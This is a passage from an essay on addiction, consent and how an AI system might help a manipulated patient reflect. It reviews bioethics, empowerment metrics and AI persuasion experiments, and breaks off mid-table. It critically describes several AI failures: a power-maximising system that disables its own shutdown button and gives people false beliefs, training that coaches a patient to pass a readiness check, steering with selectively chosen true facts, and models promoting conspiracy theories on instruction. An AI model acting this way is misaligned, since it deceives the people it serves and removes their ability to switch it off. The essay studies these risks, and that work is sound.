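4. Clinicians who make such an offer should not take capacity for granted.

Charland originally went further and suggested presuming that people in heroin trials lacked capacity until someone showed otherwise. By 2020 he admitted that this might have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole", and instead asked researchers to assess people whose capacity is in reasonable doubt. He wanted repeated assessments, because someone who can decide in the morning may lose that capacity after an unexpected trigger in the afternoon. *Problems of Control* notes that his reasoning closely resembles that of English judges in cases about patients with anorexia who refuse treatment.

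In *Addiction and autonomy*, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu (2006) deny that addiction compels anyone. They argue that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible, and that heroin is not. Many people give it up without help, often because of money, fear of arrest or their children. On this view, the desire for heroin is a strong appetite like hunger or sexual desire, and people often consent to things under the influence of strong appetites. Wanting something harmful also doesn't prove that a person is irrational or compelled. They also think that people who approach researchers about joining a trial are likely to be sober. If all this is right, a sober person addicted to heroin can consent to receiving it.

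The Geneva trial gives them some support. After the six-month wait, only nine of the 24 people in the waiting group chose to enter the heroin programme. Charland replies that people who turn down a clinic's heroin may buy it on the street the same day, so their refusal doesn't show that they could have gone without heroin.

Irresistibility also seems too strict a test of whether a desire interferes with someone's choice. Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, observes that a robbery victim could refuse to hand over the money if enough were at stake, but we don't conclude that the victim acted voluntarily. Likewise, a desire can interfere with someone's choice even if they are able to resist it. Krieger adds that drug cravings differ from ordinary appetites in how intense they are, how long they last and how often they return.

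Neil Levy (2015), in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, accepts that addiction impairs autonomy, but argues that it makes people choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances. For example, someone who has decided to stop might give in when a friend produces heroin at a party. Research and treatment programmes don't have the features that cause such lapses, so Levy sees no reason to think that addicted people lack the capacity to consent to taking part.

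Levy's argument works well for a person who has genuine preferences and occasionally acts against them. We could check whether joining the programme fits what such a person says on calm days. The argument is much less helpful for Mara, who says on calm days that she wants the drug. If her partner's dosing changed her settled preferences, a quiet clinic would protect her from lapses, but it would not reveal what she would have preferred without him. Levy's argument can support accepting her consent to treatment, but it does not show that her preference for opioids would survive reflection on how she acquired it.

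Henden instead asks what people believe about their options. On this account, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it only because they think they have no acceptable alternative. Someone who hands over money to a robber with a toy gun acts non-voluntarily if they believe the gun is real. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, apply this to people who can no longer bear life on the street and have failed to quit so often that they think trying again is pointless. They might accept a place in a heroin trial because nothing else seems possible, even if they could resist the drug. Henden and Bærøe admit that they have no direct evidence of how people make this decision, and recommend assessing each person's circumstances instead of assuming that everyone can consent or that nobody can.

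One difficulty for this account is that having only one acceptable option doesn't make consent invalid if the person understands the situation correctly and nobody created it to get a yes. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to an operation, and surgeons rightly accept that patient's consent. But Henden and Bærøe are right that false beliefs about the alternatives matter. If Mara's partner spent years telling her that she couldn't cope with anything difficult, she may think that coming off opioids is impossible for her. Before the AI system accepts that she has rejected this option, it should find out whether she has ever believed it was available.

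Krieger argues that addiction makes it hard to choose whether to use a drug, but not to choose between sources or forms of it. Someone with a severe heroin addiction can sensibly compare a small bag of strong heroin with a larger bag of weaker heroin, or a clinic with a dealer. Krieger also rejects Charland's claim about unstable values. A man who injects xylazine despite the terrible wounds it causes still wants to keep his arm, and will look for a doctor who can help him keep it. Consent to safer supply is therefore possible, though Krieger thinks doctors should take measures to protect it.

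This distinction explains why harm reduction can begin before restoration is complete. In the second week, Mara may be able to choose between methadone and buprenorphine if she understands what they do, since either would prevent withdrawal. Her choice would not show that she can decide whether to take opioids for the next ten years, because that decision is between using and not using. A system that treated her signature on a methadone form as her answer to the ten-year question would be relying on the ability that Krieger thinks addiction damages.

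There is little direct evidence on this. Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, interviewed 53 outpatients in Spain with substance use disorders and 50 people with mild medical conditions, using the research version of the MacArthur interview. They judged that 67.3% of the first group had capacity, compared with 84% of the second. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the groups also differed in age and education. None of the patients had opioids as their main drug, and the interview asked whether they would join an imaginary trial of a headache tablet. Someone able to make that decision might still be unable to weigh an offer of heroin.

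### Motivational interviewing and who chooses the goal

Many harm reduction services offer motivational interviewing, a kind of counselling that asks people to examine their drug use, although harm reduction itself does not. The American psychologist William Miller described it in 1983, after working with people who had drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. They noticed that when a counsellor argues for change, an undecided person tends to argue against it and may convince themselves. The counsellor therefore tries to get the person to argue for change instead.

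Miller and Rollnick divide the conversation into four steps, which often overlap. With Mara, they might go like this:

1. **Engaging.** The counsellor asks open questions, listens and repeats back what Mara seems to mean, so that she feels understood and can correct mistakes.
2. **Focusing.** They agree on what to talk about. Mara might want to discuss her sleep, while the counsellor would prefer to discuss opioids.
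3. **Evoking.** The counsellor asks why she might want to change, and listens for what Miller and Rollnick call change talk. If Mara says the drug makes her miss every morning, the counsellor asks what she would do with her mornings.
4. **Planning.** Once Mara says she wants to change, they work out how. The counsellor asks what she thinks would work before suggesting anything.

Trials suggest that motivational interviewing helps people reduce their drug use, at least for a while. A 2023 Cochrane review pooled 93 studies with more than 22,000 participants. Compared with no intervention, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards and by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the following months. It had no clear effect after a year or more. Most of the evidence was low quality, and motivational interviewing did not clearly do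 better than other kinds of counselling.

These trials measured how much people drank or used drugs. By that measure, someone who thought hard and decided not to cut down would count as a failure, and someone whom a skilful counsellor talked into cutting down would count as a success. So the trials don't show whether motivational interviewing improves reflection, even where it reduces drinking or drug use.

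There is some reason to think harm reduction helps people who use drugs to reflect for themselves. Many have been told what to do for years, and a counsellor who listens may be the first to ask what they care about. A person may learn something about herself by saying out loud that she misses her mornings. Because counsellors don't threaten or deceive people, they can leave someone freer to think than an angry relative would.

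But the counsellor steers the evoking step. If Mara says the drug makes her miss her mornings, the counsellor asks for more. If she says it is the only thing that helps her sleep, the counsellor acknowledges this and moves on. After an hour she has heard herself give six reasons to stop and two to continue, and may conclude she wants to stop. The reasons are hers, but the counsellor chose which ones she dwelt on. A counsellor who wanted her to keep taking opioids could use the same technique to produce the opposite result.

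This steering is helpful and fairly harmless for someone who already wants to quit but keeps losing heart, because she chose the goal and the counsellor is helping her remember why. Mara has not chosen a goal, so a counsellor who steers her towards abstinence is directing her reflection as well as restoring it. The technique is also riskier with her because she may have learned to agree with whoever is looking after her.

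Miller and his colleagues recognise that counsellors should sometimes stay neutral and explore the reasons on both sides with equal care, for instance when someone is deciding whether to donate a kidney. This suits Mara much better, but in a 2015 review, Miller and Gary Rose concluded that listing the pros and cons tends to weaken an undecided person's commitment to change. That is a drawback for a clinic trying to get patients to stop using, but for a system meant to help Mara make up her own mind, it mainly means that even a balanced conversation can influence her, so one conversation shouldn't settle the matter.

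An AI system could adopt the listening without the steering. It would agree with Mara to discuss what she wants to do about opioids, rather than how to stop. It would ask as many questions when she mentions her sleep as when she mentions her mornings. A reader of the transcript could check this by counting the questions on each side, although the tone could still be persuasive even if the counts were equal.

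### What this means for Mara's prescription

Mara has asked for the supply to continue, but she probably wouldn't get exactly that from a harm reduction program. Krieger would reserve safer supply for people who have a formal diagnosis of severe addiction and haven't been helped by other treatments, and Mara hasn't tried any. A clinician would probably offer her methadone or buprenorphine first. She would still receive an opioid, and she wouldn't have to promise to give it up.

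The clinician would also have to be careful about the dose, because only her partner knew how much he put in her food. Starting low and increasing gradually is safer than trusting her guess. She should have naloxone at home, and whatever she eventually decides, someone should warn her that if she stops for a few weeks, her old dose could kill her.

Her supply should not end on a fixed date, as the NAOMI participants' supply did. It also should not depend on what she tells the AI system, because the system would then learn very little from asking her.

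Suppose that six months later she is in good health, collects her medicine on time and has stopped worrying about withdrawal. A harm reduction clinic could reasonably regard this as a success and renew the prescription. The AI system would still need to help her think about whether she wants this life or has merely continued the one her partner started, because nobody has done so yet. It can raise the question on an ordinary day, after a dose and again before the next one. If she says she would rather not talk about it yet, her prescription should still continue.

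## How the aim could be specified for an AI system

The AI system has to help Mara think about whether she wants this life and recognise when she has thought enough for her answer to count. The instruction to "restore her reflective capacity" is too vague for either task. Its developers need to give it a quantity it can measure, limits on how it may change her, or steps it can follow.

### Would she act differently if she valued something else?

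Armstrong suggests testing whether something has overridden a person's values by asking whether they would behave differently if they had different values. If their behaviour would be the same whatever they valued, their values no longer control it. Someone who is just bad at getting what they want would still behave differently, because their efforts change with their aims. For example, even a poor chess player makes different moves when trying to lose to a child than when trying to win.

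In his example, an AI system can secretly inject someone with heroin, after which the person chooses more heroin over a feast. The table shows what the person would choose under each reward considered.

| What the person values | Left alone | Injected, if people are always rational | Injected, if people are rational unless injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | Heroin |
| Enjoyment | Feast | Feast | Heroin |
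| Pleasure after an injection, enjoyment otherwise | Feast | Heroin | Heroin |

In the last column, the person chooses heroin in every row, so the injection has overridden their values. If people are always rational, the choice still varies with the reward and the injection has overridden nothing. We can't tell from behaviour alone which column is right, so we need to assume a model of how values produce behaviour before we can compute the measure.

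Armstrong also proposes measuring how much a person loses by their own standards, defined as the best score they could get after the injection minus the score they actually get. If they value enjoyment, the feast scores 1/2 and heroin scores 0, so they lose 1/2 by choosing heroin. If they have the mixed reward, heroin is the best choice and they lose nothing. This measure also depends on the assumed model. Armstrong points out that people lose something by their own standards whenever they make an ordinary mistake, so a system that tried to keep the loss low would have a reason to manage their whole lives.

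The system could ask Mara how she would choose if her reasons were different, since it can't give her different values and watch what she does. For example, it could ask whether she would still want her present drug if that drug stopped helping her sleep, or if a substitute relieved withdrawal equally well. If her answers change, reasons are having some effect on what she wants. Answers that never change are harder to interpret, because a committed vegetarian would also refuse meat under almost any conditions.

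### How far her actions determine what happens

Other researchers measure how much control a person has over what happens next. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined a quantity called empowerment:

E = max I(A; S) = max (H(S) − H(S | A))

A is what the person does and S is the situation that results. H(S) is the uncertainty about the result, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways they could choose their actions.

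Suppose Mara can take one of four buses. If each goes to a different town, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of them go to the same town, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every driver picks a town at random, it is 0, because her choice of bus has no effect on where she ends up.

A system can increase this number without knowing which town Mara wants to visit, or which she would have wanted to visit years ago. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with inferring what a person wants. It simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person was trying to go. When four blocks surrounded the person, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them. If it wasn't, the person reached the goal in only 55% of trials. An assistant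 that increased empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took nearly twice as many steps as with the assistant whose candidates included the true goal.

The failures happened when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it and did nothing that could reveal the mistake. A system that acts on a wrong guess about Mara's old values could also leave its mistake uncorrected, because she might stop objecting without agreeing.

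Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a game of landing a spacecraft at a marked spot. A computer copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the spot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one also rewarded for a rough substitute for empowerment. When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a hovering spacecraft can still go almost anywhere. A system that only preserved Mara's options might similarly keep her from ever choosing one.

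*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, applies a version of empowerment to harder tasks. This version, effective empowerment, measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how they actually behave, rather than how they could. In one layout of a simulated kitchen where an assistant helps a cook, the method scored 91, against 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward. The cooks were simulated, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

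Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success at whatever people want. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that they can eventually reach any situation. Neither assumption fits Mara, who wants one thing very strongly and could die of an overdose. The researchers warn that people often want things that reduce their options. For example, new parents have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children.

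Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to an ordinary assistant 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Mara's system could likewise fill in her forms and leave the choice of clinic to her. But predictability is a poor guide to which choices matter. Her request for the next dose may be the most predictable thing she does, and a system that handled everything predictable would order the refill without asking.

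### How Mara could score well and still be unable to question her craving

If Mara gets a flat, some savings, a car and a secure prescription, each one raises her empowerment because it lets her bring about more outcomes. Stopping opioids still counts as one of her options even if she panics whenever she tries to imagine a week without them, because empowerment depends on what she could do, not on whether she can bring herself to consider it.

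Effective empowerment has the opposite problem. Anyone who always makes the same choice scores 0 for that choice, because seeing them make it tells us nothing new. A low score might reveal Mara's craving, but a man who has happily decided never to drink would get the same score whenever someone offered him wine. A system could also raise Mara's score by confusing her so much that she answered at random, provided her answers still determined what happened. The measure may work better as a warning sign than as a goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses falls in empowerment as a sign that someone has lost agency, and a sudden fall might show that somebody new had taken control of Mara's money.

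Heitzig and Potham measure power by counting the goals a person could attain, in two theoretical papers, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Leaving out a discount for goals that take a long time, the formula is:

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they had it. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

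This formula combines the ideas behind empowerment and Armstrong's test, because it uses a model of how the person would act for each goal they might have. We can apply all four measures to his example, where the person could have either heroin or the feast.

| Measure | Left alone | Injected, if always rational | Injected, if rational unless injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour depend on values? | Yes | Yes | No |
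| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Neither version of empowerment changes when someone injects the person. The other two measures change only if we have already assumed that an injection can take over a person's choices.

Heitzig and Potham's approach comes closest to making restored capacity an objective. In their 2025 paper, how well people choose can depend on their situation, so an AI system has a reason to bring about situations in which they choose better. Suppose Mara has two options and picks the one that serves her goal with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), where β is 0 if she chooses at random. If β is 1 while she is in withdrawal, she picks correctly 73% of the time and has 0.1 bits of power. If treatment raises β to 3, she picks correctly 95% of the time and has about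 0.9 bits, even though her options are the same.

Heitzig and Potham show that a person like this has the most power with roughly e^β − 1 options, because having more options than that leads to more mistakes. That is about two options when β is 1 and six when β is 2. So the system might offer Mara two clinics in the first week and a longer list once she feels better.

But the formula measures only how well Mara would pursue a goal if she had it. She might score highly because she would be good at giving up opioids if she wanted to, yet be unable to ask herself whether she wants to. A developer could add "Mara has made up her own mind about opioids" to the list of goals. The system would then have to recognise when she had done so, which is the problem the measure was supposed to solve.

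Maximising power could also lead the system to do things that Mara's helpers should not accept. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. In one of their models, the system usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because a person who pressed that button would permanently lose the system's help. Mara has just escaped someone who made himself hard to leave, so she should be able to get rid of the system whenever she likes.

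### Kanwal and Tran's five constraints

In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran limit how a system may change people instead of giving it a single quantity to maximise. The system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | A difficulty in Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit | Learning what her partner did may cause her a great deal of conflict |
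| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person isn't too dissatisfied with what happened | The system could change her into someone who approves |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a reference policy | Without help, she might go on wanting opioids |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow, on average | The system could still choose which true facts she hears |
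| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the system knows about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | She may have options that she is unable to consider |

Kanwal and Tran give formulas for the first four. For bounded influence, the system predicts the person's preferences under its own policy and under the reference policy. It measures the gap between the two predictions at each step, and both the largest gap and the sum of the gaps must stay below fixed limits.

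A natural reference point is the inaction policy, under which the system never intervenes. Suppose Mara's desire for opioids would then stay at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. With treatment and information, it falls by half a point a week and reaches 4 after ten weeks. The weekly gaps between the two paths grow from 0.5 to 5 and add up to 27.5. A limit of 20 on this total would rule out the help, even if Mara had changed her mind through her own careful thinking.

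Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but is not enough when the existing path includes harm such as addiction. In such cases, they write, preserving a person's agency may require intervention. They also allow other reference policies, such as what a human tutor would do in education. For Mara, the reference might be what a good drug counsellor would do, but developers would then have to decide how much a good counsellor would change what she wants.

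The constraint on inner coherence could also discourage restoration. If Mara calmly accepts her craving and never thinks about her partner, her desires may conflict very little. When she learns what he did, she may start to hate a drug that she still craves. The formula adds up such conflict over time, so developers would have to set the limit high enough to allow her some weeks of severe conflict.

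Empowerment under uncertainty suits Mara best because nobody knows what she valued. Kanwal and Tran want this constraint to protect a person's outward options and also their ability to revise their beliefs and values. That ability is very close to reflective capacity, but they give formulas for the other four constraints and not for this one.

### Advisers that reason with the person

A system also needs a way to respond when Mara tells it something surprising about herself. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would use interviews, and perhaps records of a person's online behaviour, to build one model of who they are now and another of who they want to be. Its advice would be meant to narrow the gap between them. If an aspiring vegetarian asked whether to eat a meat dish that a generous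 host had offered, the adviser would take that aspiration into account.

The person might reply that they no longer care about being vegetarian. They may have really changed their mind, or they may be disowning a value they still hold because it is hard to live up to. The adviser may also have misunderstood them from the start. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing which version of a person to follow the Anchoring Problem. The adviser will ignore real changes if it holds people to their original values, and it will encourage every lapse if it accepts whatever they say now.

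Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the person give each other reasons. If someone disowns a value, the adviser asks what has changed. It may ask for a fuller explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. It can't veto their choice, but it can decline to revise its picture of them until they give some support for the change.

Mara's system should talk with her in much this way, but it shouldn't start from her present values and put the burden of proof on any change. The system meets her after years of dosing, so it would first model her as someone who wants opioids. Suppose she wakes up one morning and says she wants to stop. The change is abrupt and important, and she may find it hard to explain. With the burden of proof on change, the system would ask her to justify stopping more thoroughly than continuing, which favors the desire her partner created.

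Lang recognises that people can be right before they can explain why. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that doing so is wrong. An adviser should therefore support the values a person has endorsed after deliberation by default, but remain willing to challenge them. This default is of little use for Mara, who may never have deliberated about opioids. Lang also suggests that people who say they "never" held a value are probably correcting the adviser's mistake, while those who say they "no longer" hold it have probably changed. Mara's recollections change from day to day, so she may not know which to say.

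The system could keep exchanging reasons with her without treating either version of her as the standard. It would ask for the same amount of explanation whether she wanted to stop or continue, and it would discuss her first answer without requiring her to defend it as a commitment.

### A procedure for Mara

None of these proposals gives the system a single number to maximise, but together with the clinical practices they suggest a procedure:

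1. End the manipulation. The system helps Mara find out whether her partner can still reach her phone, money, home or prescriptions, and cut off his access.
2. Relieve withdrawal. A clinician provides a steady supply of a suitable opioid, which neither the system nor anyone close to her can take away.
3. Restore information. Over several conversations, the system explains what her partner did, how dependence works and what she could do now, including things he told her she couldn't cope with.
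4. Restore independent contacts. It helps her meet people who gain nothing from her answer, including some who have stopped taking opioids and some who have chosen a long-term prescription.
5. Allow time. Mara and the system agree on dates to review her progress, such as after four weeks and after twelve.
6. Ask her. The system puts the question before and after a dose and on different days, and someone else asks her at least once.
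7. Keep steps reversible. Where it can, the system starts with choices she can undo, such as a prescription she can change.
8. Stop at a stated threshold. Once Mara meets it, the system accepts her answer and helps her act on it.

The steps are in this order partly because later ones depend on earlier ones. Mara will take in very little about her history while she is in withdrawal, and she can't judge what the system tells her if she talks to no one else. But the steps can overlap, so an old friend could visit in the first week.

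One of Heitzig and Potham's models gives some theoretical support for asking more than once, as in the sixth step. In this model, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and cares slightly less about goals that take longer to reach. The system does best by asking for one confirmation before it obeys. Further confirmations would prevent a few more mistakes, but they cause delay and give the person more chances to reject a correct order by accident. If the system asked Mara to confirm the same decision every day for a year, she would eventually say no.

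The threshold should be specific enough that two people could check it independently. It might require that Mara can explain her history and main options in her own words, and can describe a reasonable life both with and without opioids. A clinician who doesn't work for the system's developer would check both abilities. It might also require her to give a considered answer on two days at least a week apart, with nobody present who controls her supply or housing. Her answers could differ, since she might sensibly decide she wants more time, but she should be able to explain the change.

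The threshold doesn't depend on which option Mara chooses. After she meets it, the system could still check in with her occasionally. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, suggests such periodic check-ins. Mara could change her mind at any of them, but she wouldn't have to meet the threshold again to keep her prescription.

### How the procedure could go wrong

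If a developer rewarded the system whenever Mara met the threshold, training would favour teaching her what to say. For example, if clinicians like to hear about consequences, the system could practise with her until she mentions how daily pharmacy visits affect her job. Her score would rise even though she had thought no harder about what she wants. To reduce this risk, developers shouldn't reward the system for her result in training or give it the clinician's questions in advance. The clinician should also ask about something Mara hasn't rehearsed, such as how her plans would change if she moved to a town without a clinic.

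It is harder to prevent the system from steering Mara with true facts. Before she decides, it could tell her a lot about overdoses and very little about people who live well on methadone for decades. She would have fewer false beliefs, so the system would satisfy the constraint on epistemic integrity. It could lead her to the opposite conclusion by reversing the emphasis. Developers could ask people who disagree about long-term opioid use to agree in advance on a list of facts she should hear. This would help, but the system would still choose the order, the examples and when to stop. Her independent contacts are an important safeguard because they may mention what the system left out.

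The system may also never declare Mara ready. Nearly everyone could reflect a little better, so a system that tries to maximise her reflective capacity always has a reason to postpone her decision. It would resemble the copilot that kept the spacecraft hovering. This mistake is easy to overlook because each extra week of preparation seems prudent and nobody sees the life she would otherwise have been living. A system rewarded for finishing quickly might instead accept whatever she said on the first calm afternoon.

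A fixed threshold helps with both faults, and the review dates help with the first. If the system still rates Mara as not ready at twelve weeks, it should have to name the ability she lacks, give its evidence, and convince an independent clinician. A general impression that she could think more deeply wouldn't be enough. If the system can't do this, it should accept her answer.

Developers could also test the system for bias before it is used with anyone like Mara. They could create pairs of simulated patients who have the same history, know the same facts and reason equally well, but reach opposite conclusions about opioids. The system should declare both patients in a pair ready at about the same time. If it declares the patient who wants to stop opioids ready after four weeks but is still preparing the other after twelve, its threshold for readiness depends on what patients decide.

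## What current AI systems do to people's reflection

Simulated patients can reveal a biased threshold, but not whether talking to an AI system makes a real person better at reflecting. Researchers have mostly measured whether people change their minds after such a conversation, which is easier.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then argued against the theory over three rounds, answering each person's reasons, while a control group talked to the model about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Participants also became less convinced of conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

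*Science*, which published the paper, later attached a warning to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release from the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data of September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses. The researchers report that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, although *Science* was still evaluating them when it issued the warning. Later experiments with new participants also found large effects, so the basic finding is probably right.

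Some of those experiments tested why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
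|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI is told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI is told to persuade without evidence or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. The groups were too small to detect differences smaller than about six points, so some of the other features may matter a little. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic.

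The conversations therefore seem to work mainly by giving people relevant facts and arguments. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though less than those who trusted it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, reports that the effect occurs even when people think the AI is a human. So if Mara's partner convinced her that nobody ever comes off opioids, an AI system could probably correct that belief without first winning her affection.

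It is less clear that participants became better at thinking. About 12 days after the first experiment of 2024, 623 of them answered six questions about how willing they were to revise their beliefs given evidence. Those who had discussed their conspiracy theory scored almost the same as the control group (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with the data compatible with anything from −0.12 to 0.20). Because participants were describing their own attitudes, the questions could have missed a real gain in skill.

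Participants who described themselves as more open-minded also changed their beliefs more. Perhaps the conversation relied on an ability people already had and gave them something to use it on. That would be enough for someone who reasons well but has false information, but not for Mara if she panics whenever she tries to imagine a week without opioids.

One hint of a more general benefit comes from two experiments described in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The participants were 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The findings suggest that one conversation with a chatbot might make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. Participants may have learned to examine such theories more carefully, or may just have come to distrust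 all of them.

### The same method in the other direction

If these conversations worked by improving people's reasoning, it should be much harder to use them to spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

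The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was just as willing to promote the theories, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. In both experiments, participants thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. Promoting one theory also raised belief in others. Misleading people can therefore change beliefs that nobody discussed, so such a change is weak evidence that someone has become a better thinker.

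Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments helped a lot. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for a theory, but still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it instead.

But accuracy alone didn't prevent the model from misleading people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The model could select true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A system could steer Mara in the same way, using only sentences that would pass a fact-check.

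In the fourth experiment, which tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised people's belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most of the developers whose models were tested had not done so.

The most hopeful result for Mara came after the first experiment, when the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. Telling people how someone deceived them can therefore be effective. But these participants had held their new beliefs for only a few minutes, and they had not been given an addictive drug.

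### When the AI is better at persuasion than experts

Most conspiracy theories are either true or false, but what Mara should do about opioids also depends on what she values. Experiments on political opinions are closer to her case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were members of the public, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

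The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still about four points behind the AI.

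The human persuaders' disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

People were also poor judges of the accuracy of what they were told. Their sense that the other side had lied barely correlated with the share of its claims that were false (0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If Mara tells the system that a conversation taught her a great deal, her report is therefore weak evidence that it did.

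The changes in opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, compared with 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

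### Why a changed mind is not evidence of better reflection

Suppose Mara wants opioids on Monday, talks to an AI system on Tuesday, and by Wednesday wants to stop taking them. She may have thought more clearly about her life, or the system may have made claims faster than she could question them. Her change of mind doesn't show which happened. An unchanged answer wouldn't show that she had failed to reflect either, since people often think hard about something and keep their view.

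One could argue that changed minds are at least partial evidence of reflection. Participants in the conspiracy experiments responded far more to facts and arguments than to persuasion without them, so they weren't just yielding to a pleasant tone. Very large changes were also more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 16% of participants moved 40 points or more away from the theory, compared with 7% who moved that far toward it. People who abandon a belief completely may be responding to the better evidence against it.

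This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people use their reason in such conversations, but it doesn't show that they reason better afterwards. They weighed reasons that the system had chosen. Reflection also includes wondering what someone has left out, and the participants who moved towards false theories apparently didn't do this well enough. Mara has a further difficulty, because no fact-checker can tell her whether her final choice is right.

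### Conversations that may disempower users

Experiments show what AI systems can do when researchers instruct them to persuade. For ordinary use, the largest source of evidence is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two other institutions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each conversation for its potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers call this *disempowerment potential* because they could rarely tell from a conversation whether the harm had happened.

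| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
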